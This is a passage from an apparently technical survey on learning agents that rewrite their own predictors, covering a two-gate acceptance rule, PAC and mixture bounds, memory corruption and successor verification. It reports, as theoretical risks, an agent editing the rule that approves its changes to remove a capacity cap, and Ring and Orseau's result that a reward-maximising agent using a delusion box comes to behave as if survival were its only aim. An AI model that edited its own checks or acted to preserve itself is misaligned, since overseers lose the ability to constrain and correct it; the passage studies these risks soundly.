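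Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so the validation error has to fall by 0.05, say from 0.30 to 0.25. The old function's true error is then at least 0.28 and the new one's at most 0.27. Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least 0.01, with high probability. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the lowest possible in the family is 0.10, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

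The rule rejects even a real improvement if it lowers the validation error by less than 0.05. For K = 31, reaching ε = 0.02 takes on the order of 77,500 validation examples, ignoring a constant factor and the confidence term. The agent can use the same validation data for many decisions because ε applies to the whole family at once.

The 2025 version included a small simulation, which the revision omits. Agents increased the degree of a polynomial model up to 30, using 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. An agent that accepted any capacity increase that did not raise training error ended with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the two-gate rule. The maximum degree was 30 and the cap was 31, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the cap and how much from the validation test. The simulation also used only five random seeds.

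The two gates protect the agent only while it keeps them. If it can edit the rule that approves changes, it could remove the cap and then grow. Wang and colleagues therefore require either that the rule be unchangeable or that every change to it preserve the same cap. The second option raises again the problem of agents that must verify their own successors.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to safety training. It treats human feedback, written principles and runtime guardrails as signals an agent has to learn from, and argues that a finite amount of correction may no longer generalise if the agent's capacity can grow freely. The argument is suggestive, but the theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, whereas the feedback an agent gets depends on what it does, and the situations it meets change as it changes.

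The same assumption separates the theorem from the bounds for sequence prediction, which allow each symbol to depend on all the earlier ones. These bounds can also hold when the hypotheses have infinite VC dimension, as they do for Solomonoff's predictor M, which has a finite error bound for every computable source. This is possible because M's bound may grow with the complexity of the source, while PAC learning requires a single number of examples that is enough for every distribution. An agent that keeps adding more complex hypotheses with small enough weights can therefore keep its mixture bound even if it loses the PAC guarantee.

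### Changes the agent doesn't choose

The rewrite bound and the two-gate rule cover changes that the learner makes itself. But its code and memory are physical, so other things in the world can alter them too. The goal-preservation theorem of Everitt and colleagues excludes one part of this problem by assuming that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. An environment that reads the agent's code and reacts to it violates that assumption.

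Ring and Orseau, whose delusion box lets an agent replace its own inputs, also considered environments that can read and write the agent's program. They call this possibility mortality, since the environment can overwrite the program. Once a reward-maximising agent can use the box to give itself the highest reward in every round, the main remaining threat to its reward is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, such an agent behaves like one whose only aim is to survive.

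Mortality also limits what a theorem about a prediction algorithm can guarantee. The theorem concerns the forecasts the algorithm would produce from a given history. If something overwrites the algorithm after round 1,000 and the machine then forecasts 0.5 forever, the theorem remains true of the algorithm, but the machine no longer runs it. On a deterministic sequence, the machine now loses 0.69 nats per round.

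Because squared errors are never negative, the expected total squared error up to the moment of deletion is still at most the bound for the infinite game, as long as the sequence comes from a source among the hypotheses. But if the chance of deletion is one in a million in every round, the algorithm survives a million rounds with probability 0.37 and is certain to be deleted eventually, so it never reaches the limit that a convergence theorem describes.

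Damage to a predictor's memory can be harmless or can destroy the guarantee, depending on how it changes the weight of the true source. If a fault divides this weight by 1,000, the bound rises by 6.9 nats, just as it would after a deliberate rewrite. When a mixture of coins with biases 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 calculates its weights from a stored record of the tosses, one altered toss adds at most 1.7 nats to the bound. But if the hypotheses are deterministic sequences, a single altered bit makes the true one look false, so the mixture eliminates it permanently.

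In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) develop a general framework for agents whose memory the environment can modify. They show that in some environments only random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose an agent must press the left button first and the right one second, but the environment erases its memory in between. A deterministic agent presses the same button both times and always fails, while one that chooses each button by coin toss succeeds a quarter of the time.

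Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and let the environment compute the agent entirely. The agent has no separate processor, and the environment's limits on time and space apply to it. They define a measure of intelligence for such agents that combines Legg–Hutter intelligence with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, under which the optimal program is the best one a given machine can run. They score the agent's starting program on everything that follows, including what the environment later turns it into. Fallenstein and Soares use a similar model to study agents that approve successors by proof.

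This approach avoids the gap between the algorithm and the machine because it doesn't assume that the machine will keep running the algorithm. But ranking programs with a measure doesn't guarantee that any of them predicts well.

### Conditions for a full theorem

A guarantee for an agent that predicts, acts and rewrites its own predictor would need at least six conditions. Existing results supply most of them separately.

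| Condition | Closest existing results | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The source, including the agent's later versions, has positive prior weight | Reflective oracles, the Reflective Universal Inductor | Limits on computation |
| Rewrites keep enough of the old predictor | Mourtada and Maillard, Sterkenburg and de Heide | Forecasts and actions that change the sequence |
| The agent can justify its successors' rewrites as well as its own | Fallenstein and Soares on sequences of theories and parametric polymorphism | Goals without a deadline |
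| The agent can compute its forecasts in time | Logical induction, speed priors | Error bounds for logical induction, slower sources for speed priors |
| The agent learns about actions it would not normally take | Thompson sampling | Mistakes that the agent can't undo |
| The machine keeps running the agent's code with its memory intact | None | |

For passive prediction, the second and third conditions seem compatible. The agent could give itself a fixed budget, say 5 nats, and subtract ln(1/c) from it for every rewrite. Each successor would inherit what remains. If the agent forms new predictors only as mixtures with known weights, a program can check for each ℓ that the total subtracted up to rewrite ℓ is at most 5 nats. Fallenstein's infinite sequence of theories allows agents to trust their successors' proofs that a checkable statement like this holds for every ℓ. None of these works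 combines the two conditions.

The first and second conditions are harder to combine. If the agent's forecasts affect the sequence, replacing the predictor also changes what happens next. The inequality R(x) ≥ c₁c₂…cₖ · ρ₀(x) still holds, but the source now includes the agent with all its later predictors. The prior weight w in the bound is therefore the weight the first predictor gave to a world containing those later predictors. The Reflective Universal Inductor can give such a world positive weight, but only with unlimited computation.

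Limited computation also makes the second condition harder to meet. A learner that always keeps its old predictor inside the new one runs eleven predictors after ten rewrites. To save time, it has to drop some of them, and it needs a reason to believe that it isn't dropping the only one that was right.

The last condition depends on hardware and on whatever else can access the agent's memory, so no proof about the prediction rule can establish it. A theorem could instead assume limits on how often faults occur and how much each one lowers the weight of the true source. Each fault within those limits would add a term ln(1/c) to the bound, as each rewrite does.
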